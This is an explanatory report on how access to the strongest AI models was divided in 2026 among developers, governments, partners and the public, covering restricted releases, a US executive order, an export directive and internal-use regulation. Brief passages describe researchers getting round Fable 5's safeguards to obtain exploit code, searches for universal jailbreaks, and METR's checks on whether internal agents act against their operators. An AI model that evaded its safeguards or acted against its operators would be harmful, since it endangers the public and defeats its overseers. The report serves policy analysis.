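# Unequal access to the strongest AI strategic advisers: developers, governments and the public

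## What an AI strategic adviser is, and why people get different ones

An AI strategic adviser is an AI system that helps people make large decisions by forecasting events, comparing options, anticipating what other parties will do and recommending a course of action. A general-purpose model, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, can do much of this, so an adviser need not be a special product. The most capable models at any time, known as frontier models, come from a small number of companies, here called developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A developer's own staff can use a new model before anyone else. Ministries, legislators, researchers and members of the public get it later, with some of its abilities blocked, or never. The access gap is the difference between the model a developer's staff can use and the best one an outsider can use, given restrictions and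 cost. This gap matters for AI policy because developers and outsiders bargain with each other over the rules, and both can now ask a model for advice on how to bargain.

### What an adviser does

*Design sketches* (2026) gives the most detailed picture of AI strategic advisers. It was published by Forethought, a research group concerned with the transition to advanced AI, and describes three tools that the group thinks near-term models could support. Suppose a ministry has drafted a rule requiring developers to hand over each new frontier model for ninety days of government testing before release, and wants to know how developers would respond.

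Forethought calls the forecasting tool "ambient superforecasting", after superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. The question "How will developers respond?" is too vague for anyone to later mark an answer right or wrong, so the tool first turns it into narrower questions, such as whether any of the three largest developers will postpone a release in this country within a year, or whether one of them will sue. For each question it looks for a reference class, a set of similar past cases that gives a starting rate, then searches for whatever makes this case different. It returns a probability, along with a warning about how the narrow questions might miss what the ministry meant. For this case, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, provides a reference class of 375 model releases by four developers between 2018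 and May 2026, some of which reached Europe late or not at all.

Scenario planning on demand works more like a war game. The ministry describes its rule and the variants it is considering, such as thirty or ninety days of testing. The system identifies the parties that matter and simulates events in steps. At each step, it simulates the choices of every developer and rival government, and a "game master" component determines what happens as a result. The system runs the game hundreds of times and looks for patterns, such as a detail of the rule that changes the result.

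The remaining tool automates open-source intelligence, which is the analysis of published material. It keeps a database of facts and earlier inferences about organisations and compares each new statement with them. If a developer told the press that the rule would drive it out of the country, an official could ask what incentives it had to say so, and the tool would draw on the developer's financial disclosures, earlier positions and past behaviour to answer.

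Forethought considered basic versions of all three achievable in February 2026. Forecasting has the clearest path to improvement because forecasts can be scored once the questions resolve. Scenarios are harder to trust because nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and any bias in the game master affects every result. Analysis of public sources is limited because much of the relevant information is private. A developer knows its own release plans and what ninety days of delay would cost it, while the ministry has to infer both, so the two would not get equally good advice even from identical models.

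Forethought expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main users at first, since the tools may need a lot of time and computing. It also worries that if more computing keeps improving the answers, those who can afford the best foresight will use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Developers are the obvious candidates to do this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) suggests that a company might use its unreleased models to optimise its business strategy with proprietary intelligence, but it doesn't document a case.

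### From training to general release

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, went through most of the stages a frontier model can go through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, gives the dates. Training produces a series of snapshots, including "helpful-only" versions that lack the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. At this point only the staff who train and evaluate the model can use it. Because of early signs of unusual ability, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems.

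Internal deployment followed on 24 February. Kwon and Casper define this as making a system available only within the organisation that built it, and they stress that employees often have more access than customers will ever get. Staff may run helpful-only versions, connect the model to the company's code and data, and rewrite the standing instructions that govern its behaviour. Customers use the model through a fixed interface, and their use is metered and logged.

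Before the announcement, Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, who examined it for risks such as cyberattack, weapons development and harmful manipulation. Testers tend to have little time. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen reports that one evaluator had three weeks to test OpenAI's GPT-5 and one had eight days to test GPT-5.5.

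In April, six weeks after its own staff began using Mythos Preview, Anthropic opened it to a limited set of organisations that maintain important software. They could use it only for cybersecurity work. Limiting a model to approved organisations in this way is called restricted release, and those organisations are often called trusted partners. Since June the US government has helped choose them, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

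Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, fifteen weeks after its own staff had started work with Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) covered it as the first model of that class on open sale. Within days, a government directive led the company to withdraw it. Access was unequal even on the day of release, because Anthropic also launched Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

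### Five causes of the access gap

Cleo Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranks five causes of unequal access from most to least serious. It was published on 1 July 2026, while Fable 5 was still off the market. Nardo focuses on safety researchers, auditors and similar groups, and leaves out governments because they have leverage of their own and the public because Nardo thinks the strategic questions differ. The same causes also affect governments and the public.

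Non-release ranks first. The developer keeps its best model to itself or supplies it only to a few chosen partners, and nobody else can buy it at any price. Anthropic, for example, decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available. Nardo guessed that models that strong would still reach the public within weeks, and by November anyone could buy Fable 5.2.

Another reason is deployment lag, the time between a model's first internal use and its release to a given group outside the developer. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch, but that the lag has since tended to shorten. Even after a launch, outsiders may lack access to models the developer already has. Acharya and Delaney note in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August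 2025, it held back for months another model that had performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition.

Safeguards widen the gap when they restrict outsiders but not insiders. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how Anthropic sells one underlying model to all users as Fable, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and offers it as Mythos to organisations that apply and pass vetting. Nardo expected safeguards to matter little, having seen no complaints from outside researchers, but complaints soon appeared under the post. A researcher at Forethought reported that Fable had blocked strategy and conceptual work "reasonably often" in about five days of use, and suspected that a biology filter was misfiring in some cases. This is weak evidence because it comes from one person's first week with a new product, and Anthropic had said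 at launch that it was working to reduce false alarms. But the blocked work involved reviewing documents and thinking through arguments, which is close to what a ministry would want from an adviser.

Cost and rate limits prevent some people who have access to a model from running it as heavily as its maker does. Fable 5.2 costs \$40 per million output tokens (fragments of words), or \$80 in its fast mode. A scenario exercise of 500 runs, each producing 50,000 tokens, would cost \$1,000 for the output alone. A ministry could easily afford that, but a small charity that wanted a new exercise every week would pay \$52,000 a year. Nardo expects frontier prices to rise as models use more computing, though Anthropic lowered its price with Fable 5.2.

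The ability to fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on examples of a particular task, comes last in Nardo's order. Developers can do this, and Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that a company could fine-tune continuously on its proprietary data. A ministry that can only rent the finished model cannot do the same with its files on past negotiations. Nardo doubts that this will matter much in most fields, because skill at the developers' own tasks should carry over to other people's. Policy and strategy may be exceptions, because developers focus on work such as coding, where results are easy to verify, and the model may be weaker at advice. In that case, Nardo thinks fine-tuning rights would not fix the problem, and suggests that outsiders build tests of the work they care about for developers to use in training.

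### Using a model and testing one

Much of the dispute over access concerns what the access is for. Working access is permission to use a model for one's own work, including for advice, while testing access is permission to examine it for risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a clear case of testing access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models and the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. METR used this access to assess whether AI agents inside those companies might act against their operators' intentions. The access did not permit METR's staff to plan their own research with the models.

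In the discussion of Nardo's post, one reader pointed out that METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards removed. Nardo replied that "access" in that case might mean access to study the model or access to use it, and that the post was mostly about use. Another commenter observed that studying a model requires different kinds of access, such as the ability to fine-tune it and see its internal workings. Testers can therefore have deeper access than the public can buy, without that access helping someone who needs to write a policy. For example, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for evaluators to receive the version with the fewest safeguards, but for the purpose of evaluation.

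Working access can also be limited to certain uses. The partners who received Mythos Preview could use it on their own software, but its terms did not allow them to ask it about a merger or a draft law. So a report that a government "has access" to a model may mean that a security agency tested it for a few weeks, while officials drafting AI rules used the same product as everyone else.

### The parties and their positions

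Developers build the models, decide much of what happens to them, and have a direct stake in the rules that officials write. The executive is a president or cabinet with its ministries and agencies, and in the United States it has recently vetted models and approved customers. Legislatures pass the statutes but have no obvious claim on restricted models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, that model is available to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, which leaves a parliamentary committee with Fable. Allied governments depend on decisions made abroad, and the directive behind the June withdrawal barred foreign nationals from using the models. Independent researchers want to study the models and to work with them. Civil society, including unions, charities and campaign groups, often argues with both developers and governments. Citizens live with what the other groups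 decide.

There are four competing views on who should have the strongest advisers. The first is that developers should decide, and OpenAI leaned that way in June when it objected to government approval of customers as a "long-term default". The second is that governments should get early access, so that officials can judge a model's risks and plan with tools as good as those of the companies they regulate. The third is access parity, which Nardo argues for. It would let independent researchers and watchdogs use models about as good as those used by developers' staff. The fourth is that the strongest models should be broadly available to the public, and that legislators, civil society and citizens should also have public-interest advisers, run by bodies that answer to them.

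## How access to the strongest models was decided in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic alone decided who could use its strongest model. A voluntary scheme for government review followed, as did a compulsory order that took two models off the market. By July, according to press reports, the White House was approving the partner lists of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Anthropic chooses its partners

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, the programme through which it would supply the model. Anthropic chose all the organisations that got access. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

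Anthropic limited access to the model because it had become better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks of use, it had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls. Anthropic expected other developers to build similarly capable models soon, and wanted the organisations behind the most widely used software to fix their flaws first. The company also lacked safeguards good enough to stop members of the public from using the model for attacks.

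Access therefore depended on whose code an organisation maintained. Google and Microsoft qualified, although both train models that compete with Anthropic's, while a legislature that wanted help with a bill did not. Money was less of an obstacle, at least at first, because Anthropic set aside \$100 million in usage credits. After that, it planned to charge participants \$125 per million output tokens, about three times its present price for Fable 5.2.

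The US government's part at this stage was informal. Anthropic said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with officials. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later gave a less flattering account. In that account, which O'Brien quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington in April, said in effect that he had built a cyber weapon, and "got everyone really worried". On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

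On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains more exactly than the April announcement that partners were chosen because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included suppliers to power, water and healthcare systems, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic consulted the government about the expansion but presented the choice as its own. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need such tools, compared with the roughly 200 organisations it had chosen so far.

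### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the same day. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security sixty days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark is a set of secret tests of a model's ability in cyberattack and defence. The departments set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials whether a model reaches it and so becomes a "covered frontier model". Only cyber ability counts, so under the order's wording a model could be far better than all others at forecasting or negotiation and still not be covered if its cyber ability was below the threshold.

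Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, and can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The order counts those days back from the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", although news reports usually describe them as the 30 days before public release. The government therefore gets access first, then approved partners, then everyone else, with no limit on how long the partners may have the model before its public release.

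Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. Under the order, the partners' early access is meant to support secure innovation and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the order sets no test for who qualifies and gives rejected applicants no right they could enforce in court. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, so a developer can stay out of the framework without violating the order.

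A separate clause comes closer to giving public bodies working access. It directs Homeland Security to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". A town council could in principle receive a frontier model this way to protect its computers.

Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach in the order. Its staff had been using Mythos Preview since February, but whether they asked the model for advice on those talks is unknown.

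### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. On 12 June it received an export control directive that, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users.

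The ban made nationality a condition of using the models at all, and it applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Glasswing had set no such condition, and its June expansion had reached more than 15 countries.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its Glasswing partners, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders were also sceptical of the directive. According to O'Brien, Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, told reporters that "pretty much nobody"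 in his industry saw a factual basis for it.

Mythos 5 came back first, after the government approved its return to a set of US organisations on 26 June. Officials lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day, after nearly three weeks away. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

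Foreign partners in Glasswing had to wait longer, and at the end of June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore their access to Mythos 5. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described the administration as keeping the most powerful models from its allies.

### Approval customer by customer

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone on 26 June, but instead gave it to about 20 organisations. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes the change to a government request and describes the recipients as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That could mean only that OpenAI sent officials a list. But The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that the government approved access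 one customer at a time.

When OpenAI announced the preview, it did not name the customers or give a criterion for choosing them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bipartisan bill on AI, objected that appointees were deciding who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI accepted the arrangement but publicly objected to it.

The preview lasted 13 days. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. The model went on general release the next day. The think tank regards this as when government approval for public releases became a formal practice. The order of 2 June required no such approval. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two models to export controls, a power separate from the voluntary framework, so it could not easily treat a request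 from the same government as optional.

*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC story of 17 July in which two unnamed people said the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Partners in the developers' standing programmes, Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, reportedly now needed approval through a government programme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary.

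Two anonymous sources are weak evidence for so large a claim, but the companies' own statements also support it. Anthropic wrote of "the US government's approval" when it restored Mythos 5, and OpenAI acknowledged limiting its launch at the government's request. The statements don't show how often officials turned a partner down, or why.

### The unpublished framework

The executive order's sixty-day period ended on 1 August. Two days later, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the voluntary framework was ready. The framework was supposed to settle how the government would handle a developer's model, including confidentiality and what it could use the model for, and which trusted partners would get early access.

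Officials went through the framework with companies at the White House on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller firms attended. A source who spoke to Nolan (2026) for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* remembered only a handful of companies in the room when the framework came up. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, although the order had classified the benchmark and not the framework.

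The public knows the framework's contents only through people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. This sounds broader than the order's cyber threshold, though outsiders cannot tell how the two fit together without the text. The framework does not cover open models, so anyone with enough hardware can run the latest open-weight models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot without waiting for the US government to approve a partner list.

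One reported provision could temporarily narrow the access gap. During the government's 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, for up to a month a company could not freely use a model that outsiders lacked. But officials also asked for versions as close to launch as possible, so most of the internal use before launch would be over by the time the review started.

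The list of trusted partners was also secret. It was unclear whether any foreign government could be on it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not reply when asked. A policy proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the title of trusted partner has no established criteria, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible.

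People who otherwise disagree about AI regulation criticized the arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who objects to burdensome regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that by early September federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework.

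Developers still controlled much of the timing of access. In August, OpenAI paused some model work after finding that its forthcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *AI+* (2026) contrasted this decision with Anthropic's insistence that its own safety measures were sound enough to continue.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had been one of the few foreign organisations with early access. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch. In July it ran cybersecurity tests on versions of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that had important safeguards switched off and were not available to ordinary customers.

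In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from the UK AI Security Institute so that US officials could review them first, as Koopman (2026) reported in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (City AM, 25 September). A Reuters report carried in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), said the aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The headline explanation in Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, was "Because they're American companies".

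This was a request, and the institute's access had always depended on the developers' cooperation. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. The first time was before the request became public, so it is hard to say how far Washington was responsible.

The administration changed its mind within about three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the British government early access to their models for safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal let developers decide again whether to provide that access.

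The British government stood to lose testing access, and nothing in these reports suggests that British ministers or civil servants had been using the early versions for their own work. But a government that sees a model late also has less time to prepare for what the model makes possible. For a few weeks, how early an ally got access depended on a decision in Washington that it had no formal way to contest.

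### Restrictions still in place in December

Anthropic opened its restricted models to more applicants in October. It replaced the single Glasswing list with three tiers of access for security professionals, who apply for the tier that suits their work. Existing Glasswing members moved to the Specialized Access tier. Anthropic said all three tiers would include Mythos 5.1 and later models. The brief notice contains nothing about government approval, so it is unclear whether the arrangement CNBC described in July still applied.

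The November release kept the same division. Fable 5.2 is on open sale, while Mythos 5.2 is still restricted, as of December, to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. The main change since the spring is that life scientists now have access. Anthropic was already planning to extend access to biology researchers when Mythos 5 came out in June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

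Anthropic publicly describes the kinds of people it will accept, but the government has disclosed less. Its framework was still secret in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and no publication of the partner rules has been confirmed since. Someone left off a government-approved list may never learn that a decision was made, while someone refused access to Mythos 5.2 can at least see that the model is for security and biology work.

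### Early access for policy advice

Almost all early access in 2026, both in Glasswing and under the executive order, was for cyber defence. Neither the programmes' published terms nor press reports about them describe any group that received a model early for policy or strategic advice.

Such use could have happened without outsiders noticing, most likely during the GPT-5.6 preview. OpenAI supplied Sol as a general model, and its announcement did not limit partners to cybersecurity. The company wanted to learn whether Sol's safeguards let legitimate users do their normal work. A bank or consultancy on the list could have spent those 13 days asking Sol about strategy. Because the partners' names are secret, outsiders cannot check whether any of them had a stake in AI policy.

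The government's own review period is the other possibility. In June Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to its strongest models, and computing power for government testing and research. The stated purpose was to evaluate the models and their safeguards. The executive order leaves the limits on government use to the framework, which is secret. The public therefore cannot tell whether officials who have a covered model for 30 days may also ask it for advice on negotiating with its developer.

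Developers' staff could also use the models for work other than security. While outside partners were using Mythos 5 for cyber defence, Anthropic's scientists were using it to design proteins, and eWeek reported that it made parts of that work about ten times faster.

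## The case for letting developers decide who gets a model, and when

On the day it began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI objected that government control of access "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the limited release was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo that Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes second-hand. Officially, the White House agrees that developers decide. After reports in July that it had cleared the model for general release, an official told Axios that companies need no such clearance and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

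Investors and founders also complained, mostly about unpredictability. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* describes several who wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga and has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said it was "hard to build when there's a moving target". The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the government's role "hugely bearish" for investors, who may value developers less if officials can delay their best products. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, thought government involvement was "super important" as long as it left room for broad access.

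A published rule, even a strict one, would resolve Pincus's complaint. OpenAI's objection to keeping the best tools from those who need them would apply equally to a developer that kept its best model to itself. So neither complaint is quite an argument for letting developers decide. That argument also depends on developers having good reasons to hold a model back for a while and a strong reason not to do so for long.

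### Reasons to delay a release, and a reason not to

Testing takes time, and some faults appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model exposed failures that earlier tests had missed, and that OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and safeguards. If the model had gone straight to customers, they would have encountered the failures first. Safeguards also need testing. Before the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of AI-chip time on an automated search for "universal jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards in many situations.

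Misuse is the most familiar reason for delay. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level on the company's own scale of cyber ability. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Such a model helps attackers as much as defenders, so it matters who gets it first. Acharya and Delaney use the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a new ability's appearance inside a company and its public release. Security firms can use this time to fix flaws before attackers can buy the same tool, and Project Glasswing was an attempt to do so.

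Early access can also leak secrets. Kwon and Casper, who favour more oversight, accept that how a developer builds and evaluates a model can be a legitimate trade secret. They also accept that information a regulator demands could reach competitors through a security breach or a transparency law. Acharya and Delaney worry about theft by foreign states. To reach the frontier rather than stay months behind it, a state has to steal a model while it is still internal. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took details of how its researchers design models.

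This reason counts most against showing outsiders the training methods or giving them the trained parameters. A ministry that sends questions to a model on the developer's servers receives neither. It would still learn how good the model is. A rival that obtained enough of the model's answers could also train its own model on them, but a developer takes that risk with every paying customer.

Competition for revenue is supposed to keep all these delays short. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that developers had been on a "very rapid treadmill of constant leapfrogging". A company that holds back a finished model loses customers to a rival that doesn't. If that holds, nobody needs to force releases, because competition limits how long a developer can delay beyond the time safety work requires.

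### Keeping the advice and removing the danger

A ministry comparing thirty days of testing with ninety does not need an adviser that can produce a working cyberattack. If developers can remove or block dangerous abilities without weakening strategic reasoning, misuse is a poor reason to withhold an adviser.

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot tried to remove hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro by leaving cyberattack material out of its training. It did so because it planned to publish the model's weights, and nobody can recall weights after people have downloaded them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released version solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved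 33.3%.

The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model differs from the old one mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) across hundreds of kinds of tasks. Much of its hacking skill probably came from that general training, so leaving out the specialist material could not remove it.

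Moonshot's result is more encouraging about the abilities a model keeps after the cuts. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. There is no matching score for the uncut version, so it is hard to tell how much the cuts reduced coding ability, and a coding test is weak evidence about strategy anyway. But coding is much closer to hacking than policy advice is, so if the cuts left coding ability largely intact, they should have left the ability to give advice largely intact too. An adviser could also do without some coding skill, so its developer could make deeper cuts than a company selling coding agents would want to make.

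Kimi K3's abilities had already seemed uneven. It scored close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, but The Decoder reported that British and American government testers found it far behind the leading US models at developing exploits. However, it was also well behind in mathematics, so the popular benchmarks may simply have overstated its overall ability.

A developer can block some requests without removing the model's underlying abilities. GPT-5.6 is trained to refuse prohibited requests, and separate classifiers check its output as it writes. If a classifier detects a possible violation, a larger model can review the conversation before the user sees the answer. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos shows that a company can sell general reasoning widely while limiting hacking help to vetted customers.

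Filters can let harmful requests through and block legitimate ones. Amazon's researchers bypassed the filters on Fable 5 in June, and OpenAI warned that its own might block legitimate work where attack and defence look alike. A ministry writing rules on cyberattacks or pandemics works in those areas, so it would have more legitimate requests blocked than one writing rules on copyright. OpenAI has been discussing with business customers "access calibrated to the risk of a customer, user, or workload". A policy unit that has named staff and doesn't need the model to run code would be low-risk by that standard.

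The risk of misuse justifies restricting help with hacking and weapons, and delaying access for some weeks while a developer tests its filters, but it does not justify keeping an adviser from a ministry for much longer than that. The restrictions of 2026 were a response to risks in cybersecurity and biology, not strategy. A developer could argue that strategic advice is dangerous in itself, since a hostile government or a criminal group can also use help with planning, and that may become a serious argument as models improve.

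### Models that stay inside for good

The market can keep delays short only if a developer earns more by selling its best model than by keeping it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that selling may stop being the more profitable choice.

The economic argument for keeping a model in-house is that AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable labour. If a model could do their work, a company might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. It could then gain far more from building the next model sooner than from selling the current one. Selling a model also speeds up the competitors who buy it, so a company that expects the first developer of human-level AI to take most of the market has a reason to stop selling. Stix and colleagues think it likely that a growing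 number of systems, especially the most capable, will stay in-house, "possibly for the entirety of their service period".

They admitted in April 2025 that they had little evidence of developers withholding models. OpenAI had finished a speech model, Voice Engine, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Both are examples of delayed release, which is weaker than permanent withholding. Safe Superintelligence is a better example because the start-up's only planned product is a superintelligent system, and it presumably will not release anything it builds on the way. Acharya and Delaney add "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant trained on Google's private data for its own engineers.

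Events since then support both sides. Anthropic put a model of the Mythos class on general sale fifteen weeks after its staff began using one, and OpenAI complained about a 13-day preview. Companies about to stop selling to customers would not do this. But the economic argument for withholding models has also become stronger. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI wants a fully automated researcher by March 2028, and as it gets closer to that goal, a competitor would gain more from renting the same system.

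The other half of the objection is about what outsiders can know, and it applies even if every model is eventually released. Stix and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot reliably work out from public evidence what an internal system can do, or what company data and tools it can reach. A developer could tell a ministry that a rule about a certain ability would be premature because the ability is years away, when the developer's staff may already have watched an unreleased model do it. Officials would have no way to tell, and any adviser they used would have to reason from the same public record.

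*AI Behind Closed Doors* says little about strategic advice, but two passing remarks are relevant. It quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, describing his new way of working as "I think with AI and work with my colleagues", so leaders of large technology companies were already using models for their own thinking in 2025. The paper also lists, among the dangers it does not examine, an internal model that gives the company's leadership misleading strategic advice. A company that has the strongest adviser first is also the first to find out where that adviser goes wrong.

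### Rules that start at release

Lawmakers could in principle deal with all this by regulating internal use directly. Kwon and Casper examined how far lawmakers had done so by January 2026, comparing the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced by two US senators. They attribute the gaps they found to these rules borrowing from product safety law. Under that approach, a company's duties begin when it sells a product, and a model used only inside the company never reaches that point.

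The federal bill is the plainest example because it defines deployment as release "outside the custody of the developer". Its ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules therefore doesn't cover one that the developer keeps in-house. The EU's Act does better because it covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but nobody has tested where its exemption for scientific research ends. The two state laws explicitly require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use, and to review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively".

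Timing causes another difficulty. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes every day through February while connecting it to new tools. By March it may be a very different system, but the company never had to report a change if it judged each one too small to count. Companies update products on sale in numbered versions because customers want stability, but they can change internal systems continuously because those have no such customers.

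Regulators also face a circular problem because the federal bill would let them demand code, training data and model weights only from companies they already knew were covered. They would see no sign of a system that had no outside users. New York requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their systems. Both states receive confidential quarterly summaries, but not the underlying test results or any independent way to check the summaries.

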